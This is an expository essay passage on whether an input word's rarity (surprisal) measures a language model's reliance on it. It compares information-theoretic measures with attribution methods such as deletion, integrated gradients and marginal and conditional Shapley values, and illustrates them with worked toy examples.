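The third criterion is meant to explain failures. In one of Harding's invented examples, a model judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suggests that it took "waltzes" for a verb. That explanation makes sense only if activations can be wrong about a word. If the explanation is correct, changing the activations to indicate a noun should also change the verdict. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* finds a separate criterion redundant for beliefs, and Yetman's own conditions don't include it. Reliance doesn't require it either, since a model can rely on a word without ever getting anything wrong.

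### Causes that never vary

Scrambling can miss something a system depends on. The hurricane would soon dissipate over cold water, so it depends on the warm ocean as much as the bird depends on its food. But every ocean in the comparison was warm, so swapping one for another made no difference. A system can't have information about something that never varies, even if it needs that thing.

The philosopher John Stuart Mill discussed a version of this problem. If somebody starts a forest fire by dropping a burning cigarette, the fire needs both the cigarette and oxygen, but we say the cigarette caused it. Mill thought there was no scientific basis for singling out one cause and treating the rest as background conditions.

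*Causes that Make a Difference* (Waters, 2007) distinguishes potential from actual difference-makers. A potential difference-maker is anything that would change the effect if it varied. An actual difference-maker also varies in the population being studied, so it accounts for differences that exist there. In a classic experiment on fruit flies, many things could have affected eye colour, but only one particular gene varied among the flies, so that gene explained why some had eyes of a different colour. Similarly, differences in DNA explain differences between the RNA molecules that a cell makes from it. RNA polymerase, the enzyme that builds the RNA, is just as necessary, but it does not explain these differences because it is the same throughout.

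Northcott (2009), in *Is Actual Difference Making Actually Different?*, agrees that once we have chosen a population, it is a matter of fact which causes vary in it. But he objects that our choice of population partly determines which causes we select. The flies' eye colour also depended on a protein that all of them had. In a population where some flies lacked it, the protein would have been an actual difference-maker too. *Causal selection in context* (2025) adds that researchers' aims are not independent of this choice, because what they try to explain depends partly on which causes their methods can already detect.

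Several causes may vary at once, and Waters's further suggestion is that some of them are more specific than others. A dimmer has more specific control over a light than an on-off switch does, because it has many settings and each produces a different brightness. Griffiths, Pocheville and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Causal Specificity*, give this idea a number. They set the cause to different values by intervention and measure how much this reduces uncertainty about the effect:

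specificity = H(effect) − H(effect given the value set for the cause)

Here H is entropy. The result depends on how probable we take each value of the cause to be, and without those probabilities it isn't well defined. (It also covers only one of the things that people mean by specificity, according to Bourrat, in *Variation of information as a measure of one-to-one causal specificity*.)

This dependence can reverse a ranking. Fruit-fly cells can cut and rejoin the RNA copies of a gene called DSCAM in 38,016 ways, each of which can give a different protein. Griffiths and colleagues treated these as equally likely and calculated a specificity of log₂ 38,016, or 15.2 bits, for the cutting and rejoining. The gene's sequence also affects the protein, but they calculated 0 bits for it because they took it to be the same in all the neurons of the fly's brain.

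Weber, in *Which Kind of Causal Specificity Matters Biologically?*, thinks actual variation depends too much on context for such comparisons. Counting every possible variation would be too permissive, because it would include absurd cases, such as an intervention that rewrote the genetic code after each step in building a protein. He recommends counting only changes, such as a mutation in a single letter of DNA, that could occur naturally with reasonable probability and would leave the rest of the organism working normally.

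### An instruction in every prompt

Suppose a company puts "Answer in French" at the start of every prompt it sends to a model. The model always obeys, and without the instruction it would answer in English. The instruction is therefore a potential difference-maker, but not an actual one, because it is in every prompt and so can't explain why one answer differs from another.

If the company includes the instruction in only some of the prompts, we can calculate how much information its presence gives about the language of the answer.

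| Prompts with the instruction | Information about the answer's language | Effect of removing it where present |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 bits | French becomes English |
| 99% | 0.08 bits | French becomes English |
| 50% | 1 bit | French becomes English |

The information rises from 0 to 1 bit, while the model and the instruction's effect on each prompt stay the same. The middle column therefore reflects how the company gives instructions as much as how the model responds to them. Scrambling would also give zero in the first row, because swapping identical instructions between prompts changes nothing.

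The surprisal of the instruction depends on the reference point. All of the company's prompts contain the instruction, so relative to them its surprisal is 0 bits. A language model that calculates surprisal from the text alone, without information about the company's policy, might assign the instruction 15 bits, but it would assign the same 15 bits in every prompt. We can't tell from either number what would happen without the instruction.

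Whether the instruction belongs in an explanation depends on the question. We should point to the numbers in the problems if we ask why the model answered "neuf" to one problem and "quatorze" to another, but to the instruction if we ask why it answered "neuf" instead of "nine". Someone who studies only the company's own records can answer the first question but has no evidence about the second, since every prompt in the records contains the instruction. Northcott's objection applies here too, because choosing those records as the population already excludes the instruction as an explanation.

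To test whether a model relies on an instruction, we have to consider an alternative that the company never used. Weber's advice carries over fairly well. A company might plausibly write "Answer in German", and the rest of the prompt would still make sense. A string of random characters might change the output by confusing the model, and deleting the instruction can cause other problems. If there were 64 equally likely languages and the model always obeyed, the language instruction would have a specificity of 6 bits.

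A constant instruction can also be useless. If every prompt included both "Answer in French" and "Be accurate", the presence of either would give 0 bits of information about the answers, but removing "Be accurate" might change nothing. The company couldn't tell from its records which instruction the model relies on, so it would have to send some prompts without one and some without the other.

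## How much can rarity tell us about influence?

Records of prompts and answers show which words and answers occur together, even when they can't show what would happen without a word. Rarity limits how strong such a connection can be. The measure we need is pointwise mutual information, which Skyrms's account of signals also used. For an input x and an output y, it is

i(x;y) = log₂ [p(y|x) / p(y)]

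Here p(y) is the probability of the output across all the prompts we are considering, and p(y|x) is its probability in prompts that contain x. If a word makes an answer eight times more probable than average, the word provides 3 bits of evidence for that answer.

### A ceiling on association

An output can occur with x or without it, so the probability that x and y occur together can't exceed the total probability of y:

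p(y) ≥ p(x) × p(y|x)

Dividing both sides by p(x) × p(y) gives p(y|x) / p(y) ≤ 1 / p(x). Taking logarithms, we get

i(x;y) ≤ −log₂ p(x)

The right-hand side is the surprisal of x, so a word can't provide more bits of evidence for an output than its own surprisal. For example, a word that appears in a quarter of all prompts can't make any answer more than four times as probable as it is on average across all prompts, because the prompts containing the word have a quarter of the weight in that average. The word reaches this limit only if the answer never occurs without it.

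The output's surprisal, −log₂ p(y), is a second ceiling on how much x can indicate about y, because p(y|x) is at most 1. If a model answers "yes" and "no" equally often, no word can indicate more than 1 bit in favour of either answer, whether the word has 2 bits of surprisal or 20. So in tasks with few possible answers, most of a rare word's surprisal can't be about the answer.

Neither ceiling limits evidence against an output. The smoke alarm's silence, for instance, had almost no surprisal but was strong evidence against a fire.

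The bound also requires both sides to use the same context. Suppose "not" is in a quarter of all prompts, but in one prompt the preceding words make it 99% probable. Its surprisal there is about 0.01 bits, so it can add at most that much evidence for a negative verdict beyond what the preceding words gave. Across all prompts, it may give up to 2 bits. Low surprisal in context shows only that the word added little for a reader who had inferred everything possible from the preceding words. A model may have inferred nothing from them and may rely on "not" instead.

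### What rarity scores leave out

Bayes' theorem lets us write the same quantity in another way:

i(x;y) = surprisal of x − surprisal of x given y

The second term is how unexpected x would still be to somebody who already knew the output. Rarity scores leave this term out.

Finn and Lizier (2018), in *Probability Mass Exclusions and the Directed Components of Pointwise Mutual Information*, call the two terms specificity and ambiguity. They explain both by what an event rules out, much as Carnap and Bar-Hillel explained content. When we learn that x occurred, we can exclude every case in which it didn't. Excluding the cases with other outputs makes y more probable, while excluding those with output y makes it less probable. Specificity measures the total amount excluded and doesn't depend on y.

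In one of their examples, an event has a probability of 3/8 in general and 1/2 when a certain outcome occurs. A second event has a probability of 3/4 in general and is certain when the outcome occurs. The two events have surprisals of 1.42 and 0.42 bits, but each provides 0.42 bits of information in favour of the outcome. The rarer event's extra bit of surprisal is ambiguity.

More extreme cases are possible:

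| Input | Surprisal | Surprisal given the output | Bits indicated |
|---|---|---|---|
| A name with probability 1/1024 that leaves the probabilities of all outputs unchanged | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| "not", with probability 1/4, which always yields a negative verdict when nothing else does | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| An instruction with probability 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The name has 10 bits of surprisal, so it could provide up to 10 bits of information about the output. It provides none, because knowing the output makes the name no easier to guess. A ranking by surprisal would still put the name ahead of the word "not", which has only 2 bits of surprisal but provides 2 bits of information about the output.

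### Association is not effect

The instruction in the last row has no statistical association with the answers, but removing it may still change every answer, as removing "Answer in French" would. This is possible because the ceiling applies to statistical association and not to causal effect.

Pointwise mutual information favours rare inputs even among inputs with equal effects, because it compares the output's probability when x is present with an average that includes the prompts containing x. Suppose an input always produces a particular answer, and that answer never occurs without it. Their pointwise mutual information is 10 bits if the input is in one prompt in 1,024, but only 1 bit if it is in half of all prompts.

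An input can also vary a great deal, have a large effect and still indicate nothing on its own. Wibral, Lizier and Priesemann (2014), in *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence*, describe a neuron that responds when exactly one of two other neurons is active. Neither of the two alone gives any information about its response, but together they determine it. Negation can work the same way. Suppose a model reads four equally common descriptions of a bridge: "safe", "not safe", "unsafe" and "not unsafe". Half the descriptions with "not" mean that the bridge is dangerous, and so do half of those without it, so "not" provides 0 bits of evidence for either verdict. The same is true of "un-". But if the model reads the descriptions correctly, deleting either one from any description that contains it would reverse the verdict.

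We can recover the connection in this case by holding the rest of the description fixed. Among the bridges described with "unsafe", "not" has a surprisal of 1 bit and provides 1 bit of information in favour of "safe".

A word can also be associated with a model's output without influencing it, when it merely accompanies the real cause. Suppose a model marks a medical note as urgent if and only if it contains "chest pain", which appears in one note in 32. The word "diaphoretic", which means sweating heavily, appears in one note in 64, always alongside "chest pain". Its surprisal is 6 bits and its association with "urgent" is 5 bits, but deleting it would not change the model's output. Among notes that mention chest pain, the association disappears.

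An experimenter can avoid this confusion by inserting a word at random, so that it has no tendency to accompany anything else. Any association that remains, apart from chance, must come from the word's own effect. That conclusion depends entirely on the experiment and not on the word's rarity.

### Two measures for a single symbol

Pointwise mutual information concerns one input and one output, but a word can change the probabilities of many outputs at once. Neuroscientists face a similar problem when they ask how much one response from a neuron reveals about what an animal saw. Deweese and Meister (1999), in *How to measure the information gained from one symbol*, criticised the usual measure and proposed another. For a word x and a set of possible outputs Y, the two are:

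specific surprise = the sum over all y of p(y|x) × log₂ [p(y|x) / p(y)]

specific information = H(Y) − H(Y given x)

Specific surprise, the older measure, is the average number of bits x gives about each output, weighted by that output's probability given x. It measures how far x changes the output probabilities. Specific information measures how much x reduces the entropy, or uncertainty, of the output. Averaging either measure over all inputs gives the mutual information between inputs and outputs.

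For a single input they can disagree completely. Suppose a model approves 90% of loan applications and rejects the rest:

| Approvals when the word is present | Specific surprise (bits) | Specific information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 0.15 | 0.47 |
| 50% | 0.74 | −0.53 |
| 10% | 2.54 | 0 |

The word in the last row turns a probable approval into an equally probable rejection. This is a large change, so specific surprise is high. But the decision is as uncertain as before, so specific information is 0. In the third row, specific information is negative because the word makes the decision harder to predict.

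Deweese and Meister objected that specific surprise doesn't add up over successive observations. Suppose one word lowers the approval rate from 90% to 50% and the next restores it to 90%. The words have specific surprises of 0.74 and 0.53 bits, but the pair has 0, since the probabilities end where they began. Specific information gives −0.53 and +0.53, which correctly sum to 0. Deweese and Meister proved that no other measure is additive in this way. For judging reliance, though, the total of 0 is misleading, because it doesn't show that approvals would stay at 50% without the second word.

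Surprisal is an upper bound on specific surprise, which averages quantities that each obey the bound, but not on specific information. Suppose that 90% of applications contain "solvent", the other 10% contain "insolvent", and the word alone determines the model's decision. Surprisal and specific surprise are both 0.15 bits for "solvent" and 3.32 bits for "insolvent". But specific information is 0.47 bits for both words, about three times the surprisal of "solvent". Replacing either word with the other would reverse the decision, so the model relies on both. Specific information is the better guide here, and specific surprise was better for the word that reversed the approval rate, but neither measures reliance.

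The two measures can disagree about which input is most informative. Bezzi's *Quantifying the information transmitted in a single stimulus* compares them and two others on an idealised place cell, a neuron that fires when a rat is in a particular part of its surroundings. The rat runs along a track with six positions, and the cell fires in only one of them. By specific surprise, that position is the most informative. By specific information it is the least informative, because the cell's firing rate there varies from run to run, while its silence elsewhere is perfectly predictable. The other two measures agree with specific surprise, and with the intuition that the cell represents the place where it fires. Bezzi concludes that the right measure depends on which aspect of the neuron's behaviour we want to study.

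There are infinitely many ways to divide the mutual information among individual inputs, since any weighted average of these two would also do. Laquitaine, Azeglio and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing stimulus-specific sensory neural information via diffusion models*, try to narrow the choice by adding requirements. One of these, locality, is that a change in how a neuron responds to one stimulus should not affect the score of a very different stimulus. Specific surprise and specific information both fail this requirement because they depend on the overall probabilities of the responses. The researchers derive a measure that meets it. Locality assumes that we can measure how far apart two stimuli are, which is easier for images than for words, but the problem it addresses is general. In the loan example, a change in how the model treats applications without a certain word would alter that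 word's score, even if the model treated every application with the word as before.

### Surprise as a change of belief

A related proposal replaces the possible outputs with an observer's hypotheses about the world. Baldi (2002), in *A Computational Theory of Surprise*, defines the surprise in some data as the difference between the observer's beliefs before and after seeing them. Psychologists now usually call this Bayesian surprise, to distinguish it from surprisal. Itti and Baldi, in *Bayesian Surprise Attracts Human Attention*, measure it with the same formula as specific surprise:

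Bayesian surprise = the sum over all hypotheses of p(hypothesis|data) × log₂ [p(hypothesis|data) / p(hypothesis)]

Their unit is the "wow". A hypothesis that becomes twice as probable contributes one wow before weighting.

Baldi's main example is television snow, the random pattern of dots on an untuned set. When it first appears, it is surprising in both senses. The viewer didn't expect it, and it suggests that something has happened, such as a storm or a child playing with the aerial. A few seconds later the viewer expects snow, and new frames don't change that belief, so Bayesian surprise falls to about 0. Surprisal stays high because nobody can predict the individual dots. If a frame has 640 × 480 dots and each is black or white at random, its surprisal is 307,200 bits.

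The decomposition from earlier applies here too. As *Modeling the arousal potential of epistemic emotions using Bayesian information gain* shows, surprisal equals Bayesian surprise plus the surprisal that would remain, on average, if the observer knew which hypothesis was true. For the later frames of snow, nearly all the surprisal is of this remaining kind. Bayesian surprise therefore can't exceed surprisal. (This is not true of Baldi's original version, which weights hypotheses by their probability before the data. An observation with 1 bit of surprisal that rules out a hypothesis entirely then has infinite surprise.)

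Zarcone, van Schijndel and colleagues (2016), in *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing*, apply the distinction to language. They point out that surprisal measures how predictable something is, not how useful or relevant it is, and they regard Bayesian surprise as an improvement. Bayesian surprise is an improvement only if we choose suitable hypotheses. In the apple problem, the name "Xanthippe" has plenty of Bayesian surprise if the hypotheses are about who had the apples, because it changes a reader's beliefs about that, but it has none if they are about how many apples she sold. Baldi accepts that his measure doesn't capture every aspect of relevance.

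Surprisal is a special case of Bayesian surprise, in which the observer's hypotheses are entire texts. This follows from a result of the psycholinguist Roger Levy, mentioned by Zarcone and colleagues, that a word's surprisal equals the change it makes to the probabilities of all the complete utterances that might be in progress. Every detail of the wording matters to such an observer, including the name. Someone who only wants the number of apples has far fewer hypotheses, and most of the details don't change how probable those are.

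### Saliency when there is no target

Research on vision offers the best argument for using rarity by itself. Saliency models predict which parts of a scene attract attention, and unusual parts often do. Itti and Baldi tracked the eyes of eight people watching video clips and found that 72% of 10,192 gaze shifts went to places with more Bayesian surprise than average. When all four people watching a clip looked at the same place, the figure was 84%. Their measure predicted gaze nearly 20% better than a measure of outliers. A light that keeps blinking against a still background, for example, remains an outlier but soon stops being surprising. These results only show where people look, and people can look at something without using it in any decision.

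Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2008), in *SUN*, explain why rarity should matter to a viewer at all. They assume that the visual system estimates how likely each place in a scene is to contain a target. If the features of a place, such as its colour, are independent of its location, both in general and for targets, the logarithm of that probability has three terms:

−log p(features) + log p(features|target) + log p(target|location)

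The first term is the surprisal, or self-information, of the features. Together, the first and second terms give the pointwise mutual information between the features and the target. When someone looks at a scene without searching for anything in particular, there is no target, so Zhang and colleagues leave out the second term. If no location is favoured either, only self-information remains, and the most salient location is the one with the rarest features.

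Suppose red patches make up 1/64 of a scene and purple patches 1/1024. A viewer with no target should look at purple first, since it has 10 bits of self-information and red has 6. Now suppose she wants berries, and half of all berry patches are red and 1/1024 are purple. Red then provides 6 − 1 = 5 bits of evidence for a berry, and purple provides 10 − 10 = 0.

Ranking by rarity is sensible for a viewer who has no target. But someone explaining a model's output always has a target, the output itself, so they don't have the same reason to leave out task relevance.

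## Do attribution methods keep rarity and reliance apart?

Unlike surprisal, attribution methods depend on the model's output, so they should be better at separating the words a model relies on from words that are merely rare. Most give a score of zero to a rare word that the model does not use. But several give the rarer of two words a higher score even when the model relies on both equally, and one widely used method can give a nonzero score to a rare word that the model does not use. These differences come mainly from what each method compares the input with.

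### What each method compares the input with

The simplest method is to delete a word, run the model again and record how far the probability of its original answer falls. Another is to replace the word. In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) replace each token with others that have a similar embedding, which is a list of numbers representing the token. Because a model often answers the same prompt differently each time, they sample many answers to the original and altered prompts and compare the two sets. The score depends on the substitute. If the nearest neighbour of "not" is "never", then "not" may score close to zero even in a model that depends heavily on the negation.

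Gradient methods make a much smaller change to the input. A gradient is the rate at which the output changes as we nudge one of the input's numbers, which for text means a number in a token's embedding. In the model f = 2a + 3b, the gradients are 2 and 3, however often a and b occur. But a nudge can have almost no effect even when a larger change would greatly alter the output. Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, point out that gradients approach zero when a language model gives the next word a probability close to 1. All the preceding words then get low scores, including any whose removal would change the prediction.

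Integrated gradients cover a larger distance. They start from a baseline, often an input of all zeros, and move in a straight line to the actual input:

score = (actual value − baseline value) × average gradient along the line

The scores given to all the parts of the input, called features, add up to the difference between the actual output and the baseline output.

Shapley values also add up to this difference. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's earnings among its members. To compute them, we add the features to the input one at a time, note how much each one changes the output, and average over every possible order. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives the example of a model that cubes the sum of two numbers. With a baseline of 0 and 0 and an input of 5 and 1, the output rises from 0 to 216. If we add the 5 first, it contributes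 125 and the 1 contributes 91. In the other order, the 1 contributes 1 and the 5 contributes 215. Averaging the two orders gives Shapley values of 170 for the 5 and 46 for the 1, while integrated gradients give 180 and 36.

A feature needs some other value until we add it. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes three common choices, which produce the three kinds of Shapley value in this table.

| Method | What it compares the input with |
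|---|---|
| Deletion | The same input without the word |
| Replacement | The same input with a chosen substitute |
| Gradient | An almost identical input |
| Integrated gradients | A baseline, by way of the points in between |
| Baseline Shapley | Mixtures of the input and one baseline |
| Marginal Shapley | Mixtures of the input and cases drawn from a dataset |
| Conditional Shapley | Cases in the dataset that share some of the input's features |

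Unsurprisingly, the methods disagree. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite results for six methods on four tasks, where the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that we can learn about the model from such a disagreement only if the methods make the same comparison.

### How the baseline brings in frequency

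Consider a model that adds up yes-or-no features, each multiplied by a weight w. The features occur independently of each other. Let x be 1 if a feature is present and 0 if it is absent, and let p be its frequency in the dataset. Before we know whether the feature is present, its expected contribution to the output is wp. Once we know, its contribution is wx. The order in which we add features makes no difference in this model, so the marginal Shapley value is

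score = w(x − p)

Now take two features that both have a weight of 1. One is present in 1% of cases and the other in 95%.

| | Present in 1% | Present in 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal when present (bits) | 6.64 | 0.07 |
| Effect of deleting it | 1 | 1 |
| Score when present | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| Score when absent | −0.01 | −0.95 |
| Average size of score over all cases | 0.02 | 0.095 |

Deleting either feature lowers the output by 1, but when both are present the rare one scores about 20 times as much. In fact, p is 2 raised to minus the feature's surprisal, so the score of a feature that is present is

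score = w(1 − 2^(−surprisal))

If the weights are equal, ranking the features that are present by Shapley value gives the same order as ranking them by surprisal. In this model, rarity increases the credit for features the model uses, but a feature with a weight of 0 scores 0 however rare it is.

The ranking reverses in the last row of the table, which averages the absolute value of each feature's score over all cases. This average, often used to judge a feature's overall importance, is 2p(1 − p) here. The rare feature is nearly always absent and then scores only −0.01, while the common feature scores −0.95 whenever it is missing. The rare feature can therefore rank first in the explanation of a single case and last in a summary of the whole dataset, although the model gives both features the same weight.

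Sundararajan and Najmi see a similar example as a fault, since a reader could conclude that the model treats the two features differently. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, disagree because they think the value further from its average does contribute more to the output's distance from its own average.

Both positions are reasonable because they answer different questions. The rare feature better explains why this output is higher than usual. To find out what would happen without each feature, we should use a baseline in which both are absent, and then both score 1. The two answers can differ greatly. For example, an instruction that appears in every prompt has a p of 1, so its marginal Shapley value is 0 whatever its weight.

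Using a single baseline still requires choosing one. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest that, for someone refused a loan, the baseline should match the applicant in anything they can't change, because the explanation is meant to help them decide what to do next. Age would then score 0 even if the model relied on it.

### True to the model or true to the data?

Marginal and conditional Shapley values can differ when features are not independent. The earlier medical model marks a note as urgent if and only if it contains "chest pain", which appears in one note in 32. "Diaphoretic" appears in half of the notes with "chest pain" and in no others. For a note with both terms, the marginal values are 0.97 for "chest pain" and 0 for "diaphoretic". The conditional values are 0.48 for each, because knowing that a note contains "diaphoretic" is enough to infer that it also contains "chest pain".

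Janzing and colleagues argue that this is a mistake. The inputs to a program cause its output, and we can change one input without changing the others, however they are related in the world. On their view, we should intervene on a feature by setting its value, then draw the remaining features from the dataset without regard to that value. This gives the marginal values, which are therefore also called interventional. Conditional values are also called observational. The popular program SHAP defined its values as conditional but approximated them with marginal ones. Janzing and colleagues concluded that the definition was wrong and that the marginal values were the ones to use.

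Rarity makes the problem with conditional values worse. If only one of 1,000 word problems is about Xanthippe, knowing the name is enough to identify the problem and therefore the model's answer, so the name gets credit even if the model never uses it. Sundararajan and Najmi show that if every feature value in an input is unique in the dataset, all the features get equal scores, whether or not the model uses them. They also trained a linear model on data from diabetes patients. The model did not use seven of its ten features, but the conditional values for those seven were not zero. Grouping similar patients makes the scores less sensitive to unique values, but it is unclear how similar the patients should be.

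Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) that the choice should depend on the purpose. They trained a model to predict whether borrowers would default, then changed each applicant's highest-ranked features to their average values, one after another. The predicted risk fell much faster when they followed the interventional ranking. This shows which ranking describes the model, although the result is almost guaranteed because the interventional score in a linear model is the effect of changing a feature to its average.

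Their second example favoured observational values. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a response to a drug that depended on 40 of them. They then trained a model that tends to use only a few genes from each correlated group. The observational ranking found more of the 40 genes because it also gave credit to genes the model hadn't used. A biologist looking for genes to test would prefer this ranking, since she cares about the disease and not about which of several similar genes one model happened to use.

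Interventional values are therefore the better choice for questions about reliance. The main objection is that they require impossible combinations of features, such as a six-year-old with a mortgage. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional values, says that a model's output for such cases has little practical relevance. *InstaSHAP* also says that baseline and marginal methods put too much emphasis on the model's algebra and too little on the data's statistics. The dispute continues, with *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) describing the conditional version as standard.

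There is also a third position. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) includes a feature's effects on other features in the real world as well as its direct effect on the prediction. If exercise lowers blood pressure and a model uses both, exercise gets credit for both routes. (Confusingly, *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* (2025) uses "interventional" for a baseline that follows the causal structure of the data.)

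### Scores that hardly depend on the model

An attribution method can fail in a more basic way, by giving similar scores whatever the model has learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). A saliency map shows which parts of an image score highest. They replaced a trained model's weights with random numbers, in some or all of its layers, and checked whether the maps changed. In another test, they compared a normally trained model with one trained on randomly shuffled labels. They compared maps using measures that included rank correlation and structural similarity, according to *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024).

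The maps from guided backpropagation and a related method, Guided Grad-CAM, hardly changed. Guided backpropagation calculates gradients backwards through a model, discarding the negative ones along the way. According to the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), both methods are essentially edge detectors. Neighbouring pixels differ sharply at an edge, so a pixel there is hard to predict from those around it. The maps may therefore have been closer to showing the surprisal of the image than what the model relied on.

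Surprisal itself would fail this test if we calculated it with a separate language model, because randomising the weights of the model we wanted to explain would leave every score the same.

Later accounts differ on how many methods passed. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) says only two fully passed, but Sarpong and Commey list four as passing both tests, including plain gradients and integrated gradients. One possible reason is that maps sometimes looked alike even when they differed on a numerical measure.

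Failing the test is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that results depend on the task. Guided backpropagation passed when images contained more than one object and only one of them determined the correct label. When an image has a single object, maps from a trained model and a random one may both highlight it because there is nothing else to highlight. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) adds that the original tests ignored whether scores were positive or negative, which may have distorted some results.

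Passing a test of whether attributions change when a model's weights change is also weak evidence that a method measures reliance. Conditional Shapley values should pass, but they can still give credit to a word that the model ignores.

### A score made of two surprisals

In May 2026, Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues proposed a new score for language models in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026). It compares the probability of a response given the whole prompt with its probability when one token is unknown:

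score = log₂ [p(response | prompt) / p(response | prompt with the token unknown)]

To calculate the second probability, they try every token in the model's vocabulary in that position and weight each result by that token's probability given the rest of the prompt, including the words that follow. The comparison is therefore with what the model predicts for that position.

This is the pointwise mutual information between the token and the response, with the rest of the prompt held fixed, so Bayes' theorem again makes it a difference between two surprisals:

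score = surprisal of the token given the rest of the prompt − surprisal of the token given the rest of the prompt and the response

The ceiling on association therefore applies here too, and it affects predictable words most. If a response occurs if and only if a certain word is present, the word scores 10 bits when its probability given the rest of the prompt is 1/1024, but only 0.15 bits when that probability is 0.9. Like marginal Shapley values, the score gives 0 to words that make no difference but favours rarer words among those that do.

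Shilpika and colleagues tested the score on eight small models and seven prompts. Tokens with scores near zero were mostly in positions with low entropy, where the rest of the prompt left few alternatives. The highest possible score is usually low there, even for a token the model relies on.

They call a token "noise" if it is hard to predict but has almost no effect on the response. They expect a well-trained model to find few noise tokens in a reasonable prompt, and they treat the larger number in two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, as evidence of poor training. I expect many exceptions, because "Xanthippe" is a noise token for any model that solves the apple problem and replies with just a number.

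The score is still useful for finding words that make a response *less* likely. One small Llama model gave a muddled response to a question that began with the label "Passage". Part of that word had a negative score, so the researchers changed the label to "Sentence", and the model answered coherently. The new method usually predicted the effects of changing the prompt better than five others or came close, but it was tested on only seven prompts, which are too few to establish much.

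### Rare words at the extremes

Even a method with no bias towards rare words can rank them highest, because an average of a few scores varies more than an average of many. Kreiss, Wang and Potts (2020), in *Modeling Subjective Assessments of Guilt in Newspaper Crime Narratives*, asked people to read 1,821 crime stories, rate how likely the suspects were to be guilty, and highlight the words that had influenced them. They trained models based on BERT, a language model, to predict the ratings, and scored each word with integrated gradients. Average scores varied most among infrequent words, as did the proportion of a word's occurrences that readers highlighted.

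Chance could explain much of this. If individual scores are equally variable for all words, the average for a word that occurs 25 times has ten times the standard deviation of the average for one that occurs 2,500 times. The highest and lowest averages will then mostly belong to rare words, even if the model treats all words alike. Kreiss and colleagues excluded words that occurred fewer than 25 times from their analysis of the highlighting for a similar reason. Totals, by contrast, tend to be highest for common words. The number of times readers highlighted a word correlated with its frequency at 0.97.

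But some rare words probably do have more influence. Oh and Schuler measured the importance of each earlier word in a small OPT language model by removing that word's contribution from the final calculation of the next word's probability. The strongest predictor of a word's importance was its pointwise mutual information with the next word in a large collection of news. "Wedding", for example, makes "groom" more likely. A grammatical connection between the two words was a weaker predictor, and whether they referred to the same thing was weaker still. Importance and pointwise mutual information are both logarithms of probability ratios, so we should expect some agreement between them. Still, a word that occurs in few contexts can be a strong clue to what comes next, and this model seems to have used such clues.

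### What deletion can miss

Deletion has no built-in preference for rare words, and it is close to our definition of reliance. Its main weakness is that removing a word can leave an input unlike anything the model saw in training. As Sarpong and Commey explain, the output may then change because the input is strange, not because the missing word mattered. This could exaggerate a model's reliance on *predictable* words. For example, "of" is easy to guess in "6 of them", but deleting it leaves the odder phrase "6 them".

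One remedy, called ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), is to remove the highest-ranked features from all the training data and train a new model on what remains, so that the changed inputs are not unfamiliar to it. If the ranking is good, the new model's accuracy should fall further than after random removals. But the new model may learn to use different features from the original, so ROAR is better at showing what the task requires than what the original model relied on. It also takes a lot of compute, because every test involves training another model.

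Deleting either of two redundant copies of an instruction such as "Answer in French" also has an effect of 0. We can compare this with a prompt in which a model responds to a two-word password only if both words are present. Scoring the response 1 if it occurs and 0 if it doesn't gives these effects:

| | Delete the first | Delete the second | Delete both | Shapley values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
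| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

The Shapley values here use a baseline with neither part present. They show that both copies of the instruction matter, which deleting one copy at a time doesn't show, but we can't use them to tell redundant copies from words that are both necessary. For that, we have to delete the parts separately and together. Testing every combination soon becomes impractical, since a 20-word prompt has more than a million combinations.

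When a prompt repeats an instruction such as "Answer in French", the first copy makes the second easier for a language model to predict, so the first usually has higher surprisal. Yet the two copies are interchangeable, and deleting the first has no more effect than deleting the second.

### Varying surprisal and relevance separately

A better test of an attribution method would vary surprisal and relevance independently. In the apple problem, we can name the person either "Mary" or "Xanthippe" and then ask either "How many did she sell?" or "Who had the apples?" The choice of name changes the name's surprisal, and the question determines whether the name is relevant. Because the question comes after the name, it doesn't affect the surprisal that a language model calculates from the preceding text.

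In each of the four versions, we replace the name with "Alice" and see whether the answer changes. The table shows what would happen with a model that always answers correctly and gives only a number or a name. It assumes that "Mary" has a probability of 1/16 and "Xanthippe" 1/8192, whether we condition on just the preceding text or on all the rest of the prompt.

| Name | Question | Surprisal (bits) | Does the answer change? | Probabilistic attribution score (bits) |
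|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | How many? | 4 | No | 0 |
| Xanthippe | How many? | 13 | No | 0 |
| Mary | Who? | 4 | Yes | 4 |
| Xanthippe | Who? | 13 | Yes | 13 |

The probabilistic attribution score depends on both the name and the question, although surprisal depends only on the name and the model's reliance depends only on the question. Marginal Shapley values for the probability of the original answer, with the rest of the problem held fixed, would be 0 in the first two rows and 0.94 and 0.9999 in the others, so they are also higher for the rarer name, but only slightly. Conditional Shapley values could be misleading in the second row, where "Xanthippe" might get credit for the number of apples if no other problem in the dataset mentioned her.

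We should judge the method by whether replacing a name changes the model's answer, not by whether the name is relevant, because a good method should detect reliance on an irrelevant name. Different scores for the two names are evidence of a bias towards rarity only if replacing either name has the same effect on the answer.

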